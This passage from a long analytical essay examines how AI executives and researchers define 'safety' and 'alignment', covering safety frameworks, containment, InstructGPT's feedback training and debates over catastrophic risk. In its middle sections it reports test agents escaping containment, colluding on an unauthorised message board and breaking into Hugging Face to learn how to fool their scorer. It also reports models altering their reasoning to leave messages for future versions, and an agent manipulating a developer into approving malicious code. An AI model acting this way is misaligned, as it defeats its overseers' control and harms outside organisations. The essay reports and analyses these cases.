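Willingness to pay differs just as much. If an emptied account costs $20,000, the faulty agent costs each customer an average of $20 a year, and a customer who switches to a sound one saves the full $20. For the weapon, suppose the model's flaw adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. If each life is worth $10 million, preventing those deaths is worth $10 billion a year, or $1.25 for each of the world's eight billion people. A customer who switches to a safer model doesn't save the $1.25, because the attacker can go on using the dangerous one.

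The comparison with cars hides this problem. Car buyers have good reason to pay for airbags because they are usually in the car when it crashes. The victims of the weapon are more like pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought.

Liability could close part of the gap by making a company pay for harm to strangers. Zuckerberg and Wang rely on it, and so does Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who advised AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued, according to the headline of *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026). Lawsuits can be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims about Facebook and Instagram. But victims of an attack would have to show that a particular model had contributed to it, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the largest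 harms and provides no protection against extinction.

The third requirement, that the same work prevents both kinds of failure, is partly met. Training an agent to stay within its instructions helps protect a bank account, and an agent that exceeds its authority in small matters may do so in large ones. Defences against hackers who try to hijack an agent also help in both cases. Other improvements do nothing about the weapon or make matters worse. A model that follows instructions faithfully will also follow an attacker's unless something else stops it, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will give the attacker better advice.

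### What the companies' researchers published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, September 2024) gives some idea of how far commercial and catastrophic-risk research overlapped in practice. The review collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only papers that could help developers build systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents, and that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there.

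This left 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to the best fit among eleven areas, and used a language model to check their choices. They then asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Area of research | Papers | What a company gains from it |
|---|---|---|
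| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models that offend fewer people |
| Mechanistic interpretability (finding out how a model reasons internally) | 19 | Clues for building better models, and an advantage in hiring |
| Robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs) | 10 | Products that customers can use where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
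| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little, because the remedies may make agents less useful |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback is the clearest case of overlap between safety and product quality, since researchers developed it for safety and then found that it made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Companies also have an obvious reason to want robustness. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users, which hurt the company's reputation.

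The remaining eight papers covered honesty, removing dangerous knowledge from models, designs that are safe from the start, and AI deliberately built to be deceptive so that researchers can test remedies on it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or on controlling a model that its developers don't trust. They doubted that companies would become much more motivated to study safe designs, deliberately deceptive AI or interacting systems, and suggested that governments and philanthropists might have to pay for this research.

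The review suggests that the companies published most where the work also had a commercial use. Interpretability fits this pattern less well, since customers hardly notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's values and history might be the reason. The review does not show that companies neglected catastrophic risk in favour of their products, because every paper in it related to large-scale risks.

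Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Companies keep some research secret, especially on robustness, where publication could help attackers, and a paper may take a week or a year. The figures are also more than two years old. The review had found only one paper that demonstrated worrying behaviour, as the blackmail experiment Levy mentioned does. The absence of papers on interacting systems looks worse since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of the hundreds of agents in a test had escaped and infiltrated a website.

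### Is safety just marketing?

If a reputation for safety brings in customers, a company has a reason to cultivate one whether or not it does the work to earn it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of this, saying it marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" that it is now dropping to show it is "open for business". She thinks that since its first safety policy the company has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from today's chatbots, including ordinary errors. People have already used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government.

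Huang suspects the industry of a different sales technique. At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, he said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him: "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a related charge against Anthropic in 2025, calling its warnings a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear mongering". Huang has his own commercial interest, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly. The cybersecurity problem was also real, as AI agents had broken into other companies' systems by the time he spoke.

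When Levy asked Daniela Amodei about the charge of fear-mongering, she denied it and said Anthropic had talked about risks since before it had a product to sell. The company can also point to work that few customers would think to ask for. It removes papers on potentially dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, and its investigators have caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure in Vietnam. It also supported a California law that makes developers disclose how they try to avert catastrophic risks, which annoyed an administration whose goodwill would benefit it greatly.

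Her brother, Dario Amodei, doesn't claim that the market will take care of safety. He said in an interview that Anthropic was under great commercial pressure and made it "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do" (Fortune, 2026). In November 2025, he had told CBS that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and said that the government should regulate AI more heavily (Rogelberg, 2025). Both Amodeis can be right if they mean different kinds of safety work. Customers will pay for a model that hallucinates less, but they have little reason to pay Anthropic to keep virus research out of Claude's training data.

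## Safety as preventing catastrophe and loss of control

Ilya Sutskever is one of the few AI executives who have said which kind of safety they mean. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. The next month he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* reports the remark and objects that this definition is too narrow, since a system might also perpetuate racial bias, invent answers or deceive its users.

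Only part of the objection counts against Sutskever. He did set aside content safety and product reliability, which cover racial bias and invented answers. But deception falls within the kind of safety he meant, because people would struggle to control a superintelligent system if they couldn't trust what it told them.

Sutskever was unusually free to separate preventing catastrophe from moderating content. He told Bloomberg that his company would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it had no users to moderate and no customers to reassure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to do both, and they often call both "safety". Sutskever's comparison to nuclear safety conveys how much harm he has in mind but not how to prevent it. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor melts down, and a regulator outside the company decides whether it may run one. In 2024 nobody had comparable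 knowledge about superintelligence, and no regulator licensed work on it.

### Containing a system and aligning it

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, divides Sutskever's kind of safety into containment and alignment. In a post on X on January 7, 2026, he complained that people talk about the two as if they were interchangeable. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) explains that containment means setting and enforcing boundaries on an AI system, while alignment means making sure that the system reflects human values and acts in humanity's interests. Suleyman thinks that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely", and that containment has to come first.

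Suppose a company gives an agent access to its bank account. It could contain the agent by capping the payments it can make, and align it by training it not to steal. A low cap limits the damage if the training fails, and a well aligned agent may do no damage even without a cap. The case for containing an agent before aligning it, as Suleyman proposes, is that a company can test a cap directly but has to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour.

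Suleyman's use of "containment" has narrowed from society's control over an industry to engineers' control over a machine. He told Marketplace, in *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), that people should always be able to slow down or stop any technology, at any point in its development or use. By September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he was talking about reducing systems' autonomy, choosing which tools they can use and keeping them inside their intended environment. A company could have all of these engineering controls and the public could still be unable to stop the industry from building something more dangerous.

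### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies define catastrophic risk most precisely in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, four days after Altman cited it at TED. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

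| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people |
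| AI research | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | The model can fully automate AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for months |

OpenAI tests each new model against the thresholds. If a model reaches High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, because the model could do harm before release.

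A more capable model can therefore be as safe as a weaker one if its safeguards improve along with it. Companies can't simply remove most of these capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that a model able to help make a biological weapon can usually help make vaccines too (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

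Anthropic has its own framework, and its protections against bioweapons show what extra safeguards involve. The company trains Claude never to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because users sometimes get around this training, Anthropic added filters in mid-2025 that block answers related to bioweapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that these filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

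The frameworks are weak as definitions of safety because the company that sells the model chooses which dangers to include and can later remove some. It also sets the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. A model at the highest risk level for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o just above low risk for persuasion and low risk in the other three categories.

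The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI now tracked a capability only if the harm it could cause was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would handle it through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

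This change moved persuasion from catastrophic risk to something much closer to content safety. Under the old version, a high enough persuasion score could have held up a release. OpenAI now treats persuasion as a matter for its product rules, which it mostly enforces against particular users after the release.

OpenAI had reasonable grounds. Propaganda usually works slowly, opponents can answer it, and researchers find it hard to measure how much one model adds to it. A list of catastrophes also becomes less useful if it includes every serious social problem.

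But persuasion can be one step in a different catastrophe. According to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*, Britain's AI Security Institute documented an agent that created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code. Such an agent only has to persuade one person with the right access, not sway an election. A ban on political campaigning wouldn't prevent this, and tests of cyber capability will catch it only if the testers look for manipulation of people as well as flaws in software.

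### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI said its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Down To Earth reports that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked and how to fool it.

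Anthropic later revealed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and Meta revealed a similar incident. In September OpenAI reported that agents had again been using unauthorised message boards and had uploaded files to the internet. It had also found that models were altering their written reasoning. Suleyman told CNBC that the models did this to leave messages for future versions of themselves, and that nobody knew why.

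The attack fits half of the usual definition of loss of control. The agents acted against their developers' intentions, but people were able to stop them, and the damage was small. The attack also blurred the distinction between misuse and loss of control. The agents did harm with no criminal involved, by using their cyber capability on targets that nobody had given them, whereas people usually discuss that capability as something criminals might exploit.

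The evidence for Suleyman's argument is mixed. OpenAI couldn't rely on its agents' alignment, as he had warned, but it was also relying on containment, which failed.

### What the executives said in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. One was the attack, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. He wrote that a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he gave no calculation for this forecast. Damage on that scale meets the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

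Amodei proposed three steps: each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei was not asking for a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two would now be valuable. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists how he would use that time: better day-to-day operations, alignment, research into how models work internally, and testing.

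Altman and Musk endorsed the essay on X the same day. Three days later, Zuckerberg rejected calls for a slowdown in the post that mentioned Meta's delay of its model Muse. Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23. The speakers differed considerably in how precisely they described the danger.

| Speaker and occasion | Risks he named | What he left general |
|---|---|---|
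| Amodei, essay | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption | How slow would be slow enough |
| Altman, reply on X | None | What "pacing the frontier" should prevent |
| Musk, reply on X | None | Which of Amodei's claims he accepted |
| Zuckerberg, post on X | Agents that don't do what people ask | Which safety problems held up Muse |
| Altman, Security Council | Loss of control, concentration of power | How much technological risk is "too much" |
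| Amodei, Security Council | Biological weapons, loss of control | What makes a new system "actually safe" |

The replies are understandably short, since a person who endorses an essay on X can rely on its list of risks. Altman also made one specific promise, to give independent evaluators the same access. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", which could mean that he accepted the essay's diagnosis, its plan or both.

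Zuckerberg's statement is harder to interpret, because the "safety" work that delayed Muse could have been anything from protecting teenagers to stopping agents from escaping.

The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reports that Altman warned the Security Council that nobody should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. He was describing what a model's owner, or the government of the owner's country, might do with it. That risk fits badly into any company's safety framework because a company can't guard against it with a filter. OpenAI's thresholds for biology and cyber concern what an attacker could do with a model.

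According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), Amodei told the council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each new system it released was "actually safe". He did not say how anyone would know whether a system was safe, but his requests to governments were much more concrete. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

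Both men faced the complaint that their companies created the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman partly agreed, saying companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again.

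Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said his company had used AI to defend itself in July and had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. If he is right, guardrails meant to prevent misuse hindered the victim of an attack by American agents.

### Altman on accepting some harm

At the start of October, Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026) puts this a little more bluntly in the headline *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*. Altman said he wouldn't give up the benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, no scams and no misuse, because people would do far more good than bad with the technology. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI", according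 to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*.

Most of this is ordinary safety engineering, which aims for tolerable risk rather than no risk, though the headline calls it terrifying. Nobody could sell cars or aspirin if products were never allowed to cause harm. Less than two weeks earlier, Altman had also told the Security Council that the industry must not accept too much technological risk for the sake of the benefits. The two statements are consistent if the bad things he would accept are small enough.

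Altman's argument is weaker on the question of who accepts the risk. Engineers call a risk tolerable when people do accept it, whereas Altman is saying what the world should accept. Patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to that risk. A government could accept it for them, as governments do with road traffic, and Altman told the council that governments should shape the most important decisions.

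It is also unclear how much harm he would accept. He listed "major hacks" as tolerable, yet OpenAI tracks cyberattacks as one of three dangers that could cause severe harm. He presumably means hacks below that level. He also listed misuse as tolerable and gave loss of control as his example of a catastrophe, but a virus that someone made with a chatbot's help would be both misuse and a catastrophe.

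No one can build AI without accepting some risk of catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that people can never reduce AI's risks to "precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. How small they need to be depends on how severe the harm would be. A yearly chance of one in a million that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, whereas an engineer might consider a one-in-a-million fault in a toaster negligible. Altman has not said what probability of losing control he would tolerate, and without a figure regulators can learn very little from his limit.

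Altman presented all this as a disagreement with Anthropic, and said OpenAI preferred a "lighter-touch" approach to regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. The companies seem to disagree more about who should have access to powerful AI than about whether loss of control would be catastrophic.

### "Human control" as a slogan

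By November 2026, executives were competing to promise that people would stay in charge. Altman said at the DealBook Summit that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". On November 22 Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Axios then reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over decisions that humans now make.

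Amodei replied angrily on November 25. He denied wanting people to surrender their free will to AI and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei was complaining about phrases such as "human control and agency" and "AI should be just a tool". In his view, the executives who used them had not substantially changed what they were building.

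This test is useful because a promise of human control doesn't constrain a company unless it rules something out. Some of his rivals pass it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Suleyman also calls AI a tool, and Microsoft has set specific requirements for keeping it one. According to TecnoAndroid, the company's new code of conduct provides for independent checks and for thresholds based on the computing power used in training, and it requires models to communicate with each other in ways that people can understand. It is unclear whether Microsoft will follow the code.

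Amodei's record is mixed by the same standard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* compares his post with his earlier statements. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to humans. In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn the work over to AI. He can defend the February remark because he distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as driving a car. The 2024 remark was a forecast, not necessarily something he wanted, but it describes something very like the handover that his rivals were condemning.

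Anthropic's behaviour complicates his case more than his old quotations do. He wrote in November that the company didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models with full autonomy, and that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but he did not say where those limits should be. Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. People still supervise this work, so the company isn't breaking its own rule. But it becomes harder to say what the supervision consists of as Claude does more of the work.

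Amodei's second essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators by the time of the essay.

### Do executives soften their warnings or exaggerate them?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a September 9 post reprinted by NDTV, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

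Nobody outside those conversations can check what people said in them, but public writing offers some support. In January, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and blamed some campaigners for off-putting language that sounded like religion or science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took his message to be that AI might kill everyone but that people should avoid saying so too plainly. That reading is harsher than the text, because Amodei also objected to demands for extreme action without evidence to justify them. Still, his advice shows that he has thought about how his warnings sound.

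Amodei's interview with CNN after Coxon resigned is mixed evidence on whether he plays down the danger. He said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Asked how likely it was that AI would kill people, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, though "not all that high". He said he used to give a single probability but now preferred to talk about choices, because a figure such as 10 percent sounds like a roll of the dice, whereas the risk is very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one.

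The two ways of stating the risk are compatible. To use invented figures, if the risk is 2 percent when the industry chooses well and 40 percent when it chooses badly, and there is a one in five chance that it chooses badly, the overall risk is 9.6 percent. Amodei is right that the split is more informative, since it shows what people could change, but only if the speaker gives the numbers. Without them, the public learns less than it did from the old 10 percent estimate.

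Some insiders speak bluntly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Coxon's claim probably fits chief executives better than the researchers who work for them.

Critics make the opposite accusation, that the warnings are exaggerated or at least convenient. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped to influence how governments would control their technology. By warning that their products are dangerously powerful, the companies also advertise that power to investors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.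 She also said that companies would rather avoid the subject of uncontrolled hacking, but Amodei used the Hugging Face attack as one of the two main arguments in his essay. Her point about military use is stronger, since none of the September warnings in the table above mentions it.

Suleyman defended the warnings on CNBC as responsible and said he didn't think they were over-alarmist or self-interested, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He runs an AI company's research, so his defense isn't conclusive. Anthropic says it has called for regulation for years. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, partly because of what safety and alignment would require. That would be an odd decision if he meant the warnings to help a quick sale. Anthropic, however, went public in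 November in a record-setting debut.

Executives' motives are a poor guide to whether their warnings are true. Coxon may be right that executives fear more than they admit, and the critics may be right that admitting some fear helps them raise money. What companies sacrifice for safety is better evidence of sincerity than how executives talk about it. Anthropic gives up some of its margin to run its bioweapon filters, and OpenAI lost time when it paused training. These sacrifices don't show that the companies are doing enough, but a company would be unlikely to make them if safety were only a slogan.

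## The meanings of "alignment"

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned about a badly aligned swarm of agents, meaning machines that act against everyone's wishes. Mark Zuckerberg was describing products that follow instructions when he wrote three days later that the market would make models "more aligned".

People in the industry use "alignment" in five main ways. An aligned system may be one that tries to do what its operator wants, one that follows instructions and gives answers people like, one that shares human values, or one whose answers have no political or factual slant. The fifth use concerns people, as when OpenAI set up a "mission alignment" team. The confusion is older than ChatGPT. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) found no single accepted definition even among researchers.

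### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls an AI system, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants.

The definition concerns only motives, so an assistant can gain knowledge or skill without becoming more aligned. An assistant who mishears a request and books a flight to the wrong Portland is still aligned. One who pads his expenses is misaligned, even if he books the right flight. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment". His usual example of a misaligned system was an AI that wants a lot of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

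Christiano deliberately left two things out of his definition of alignment. One is working out what is right, which an aligned AI would attempt and might get wrong. The other is containment, such as locking an AI in a very secure box. Mustafa Suleyman complained in 2026 that people were ignoring the distinction between containment and alignment.

Other researchers objected that this definition was too narrow. It excluded some urgent problems from "alignment", such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, and so might make them look less important. They also asked where to draw the line between an AI that is wrong about what somebody wants and one that wants something else. An AI that tries to do what its user wants, but badly misunderstands it, could do as much damage as one with a different aim. A company that can observe only what its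 model does might be unable to tell the two apart.

Christiano did not insist on the word "alignment", as long as the problem had its own name, and he did not use the word consistently. *AI alignment topics*, his undated note on research funding, uses "AI alignment" to mean building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A well-meaning system could fail to do this through incompetence.

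### How a motive became a measurement

Nobody can look inside a model and read off what it is trying to do, but researchers can score how it behaves. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) posed the more practical question of how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions".

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adopted the 2018 definition for a family of models called InstructGPT. InstructGPT was an early use of the training on human feedback that OpenAI later applied to ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it responded with more requests for stories. They called the goal of predicting text "misaligned"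 because it differs from the goal of helping the user.

They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
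3. Using another 31,000 prompts, the researchers adjusted the first model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model gives each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer it is 1/(1 + e^−*d*). That chance is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent with a one-point lead, and 88 percent with a two-point lead. In training, the researchers adjusted the scores to make the contractors' real choices as likely as possible. Reward models built this way predicted those choices correctly about 72 percent of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other (about 73 percent).

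In the third step the researchers also penalised the model for differing too much from its earlier version. Without a penalty, a model trained heavily enough to raise its score can produce answers that the reward model rates higher than people do.

The researchers turned a worry about the motives of future machines into a number that a company could report about a product. They replaced motives with behaviour, judged behaviour by what contractors preferred, and then trained a model to predict those preferences. Each substitution was sensible, since the alternative was to measure nothing. But the contractors hadn't written most of the customers' requests and had to guess what the customers wanted, so even the "intention" in the definition was partly an estimate.

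### What InstructGPT measured

The main measure was how often contractors preferred one model's answers to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Contractors also rated each answer's overall quality from one to seven and noted whether it failed to follow the instruction, invented facts, contained sexual or violent material, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. Most of the remaining questions were about content safety and product reliability.

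The other results were mixed. On tasks where the model should have used only the information it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but the difference disappeared without that instruction. It was no less biased, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

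These results are about models that OpenAI replaced long ago, and Ouyang and colleagues were modest about them even then. They wrote that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe" and that they had aligned them with a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general. They also admitted that by working on current models they were "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They defended this work by arguing that they could learn quickly from real products what worked, and that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems used the same training method as a building block.

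Christiano and Jan Leike were among the paper's authors. Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company promised a fifth of its computing power. It is hard to believe that either man thought improving a chatbot was the same as making a superintelligence controllable.

News reports gave readers less help with the term. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported that OpenAI had announced significant progress on making sure that an AI system does what humans want. That description is accurate, but it applies equally to a chatbot and a superintelligence. Two years later, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) defined "alignment" as getting AI programs to share the goals of the people who use them, and "superalignment" as making sure that the most advanced systems do not turn on their creators, which was the worry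 that had given "alignment" its importance.

### Whose values?

Executives often say that AI should be aligned with human values. This goes further than intent alignment, because an operator may want something terrible, but it doesn't specify which humans' values.

Ouyang and colleagues described whose preferences had shaped their own models. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, who also settled the difficult cases. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had chosen from a waitlist. That waitlist started with OpenAI employees, so the group over-represented people they knew. A customer might also want users to spend as long as possible on its platform, which the users might not want. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody could train one system to match everyone's preferences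 at once.

In a Lex Fridman Podcast episode dated March 25, 2023, Sam Altman said there was "no one set of human values", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He expected society to agree only on very broad bounds for what AI systems may do. Within those bounds, different countries might train models differently, and users could adjust a model to their own taste.

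This is a reasonable way to settle how blunt or flirtatious a chatbot should be. But it treats alignment as partly something users can adjust, and few people would want each user to decide whether an agent may resist being switched off. Altman's broad bounds would have to include a rule about that, and he did not say who would agree on the bounds or how.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, show how such choices enter the data. A developer can ask people which answer is better, or ask about particular traits such as honesty. It can also give raters a detailed definition to apply, or let them use their own. Under a fixed definition, disagreement between raters is a sign of error that the developer tries to remove, whereas if raters use their own judgement, disagreement is a finding about what people value. Kirk and colleagues cite a Google project that openly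 prescribed its definition of safety, basing it on the company's own AI principles.

### Political slant, and Musk on truth

Some complaints about alignment are about political bias. Fridman told Altman that the psychologist Jordan Peterson had asked ChatGPT for positive statements about Joe Biden and Donald Trump and had received a longer answer about Biden. Peterson then asked for answers of equal length, which the model failed to produce. Altman said he wasn't proud of the bias in the early ChatGPT and thought GPT-4 was much better, but that no two people would agree that a single model was unbiased on every subject. He also pointed out that models of the time were bad at counting characters. The first answer may have shown political bias, but the model's failure to match the lengths was at least partly due to this technical limitation.

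Altman said that as a boy he would never have believed he would build an early form of general AI and then spend his time arguing about how many characters of praise it had written about each politician. Fridman replied that OpenAI did discuss such issues "under the big banner of AI safety".

Elon Musk connects this kind of alignment with human survival by claiming that a truth-seeking AI will be safe. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, he argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people, because they are an interesting part of it.

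The claim conflates a model that says true things with one that wants to discover them. True statements do help with control, because people can supervise an agent much more easily if it accurately reports what it has done. But a model can be right about history and politics and still mislead its operator about itself. Ouyang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure honesty. They could check whether a model's statements matched the world, but not whether they matched what the model "believed", so they measured truthfulness instead.

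Wanting to discover the truth doesn't guarantee kindness. Biologists find mice interesting, but they still harm and kill them in experiments. An AI devoted to understanding the universe might want the computers and electricity that people use for other things. Musk would need to show that the AI also wanted to leave people alive, free and in charge, and its safety would depend mostly on that wish.

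### OpenAI's mission alignment team

On September 25, 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would become OpenAI's Head of Mission Alignment, "working across the company" (Lokmat Times). Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* describes the job as keeping OpenAI's culture and operations in line with its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

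In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI will change the world.

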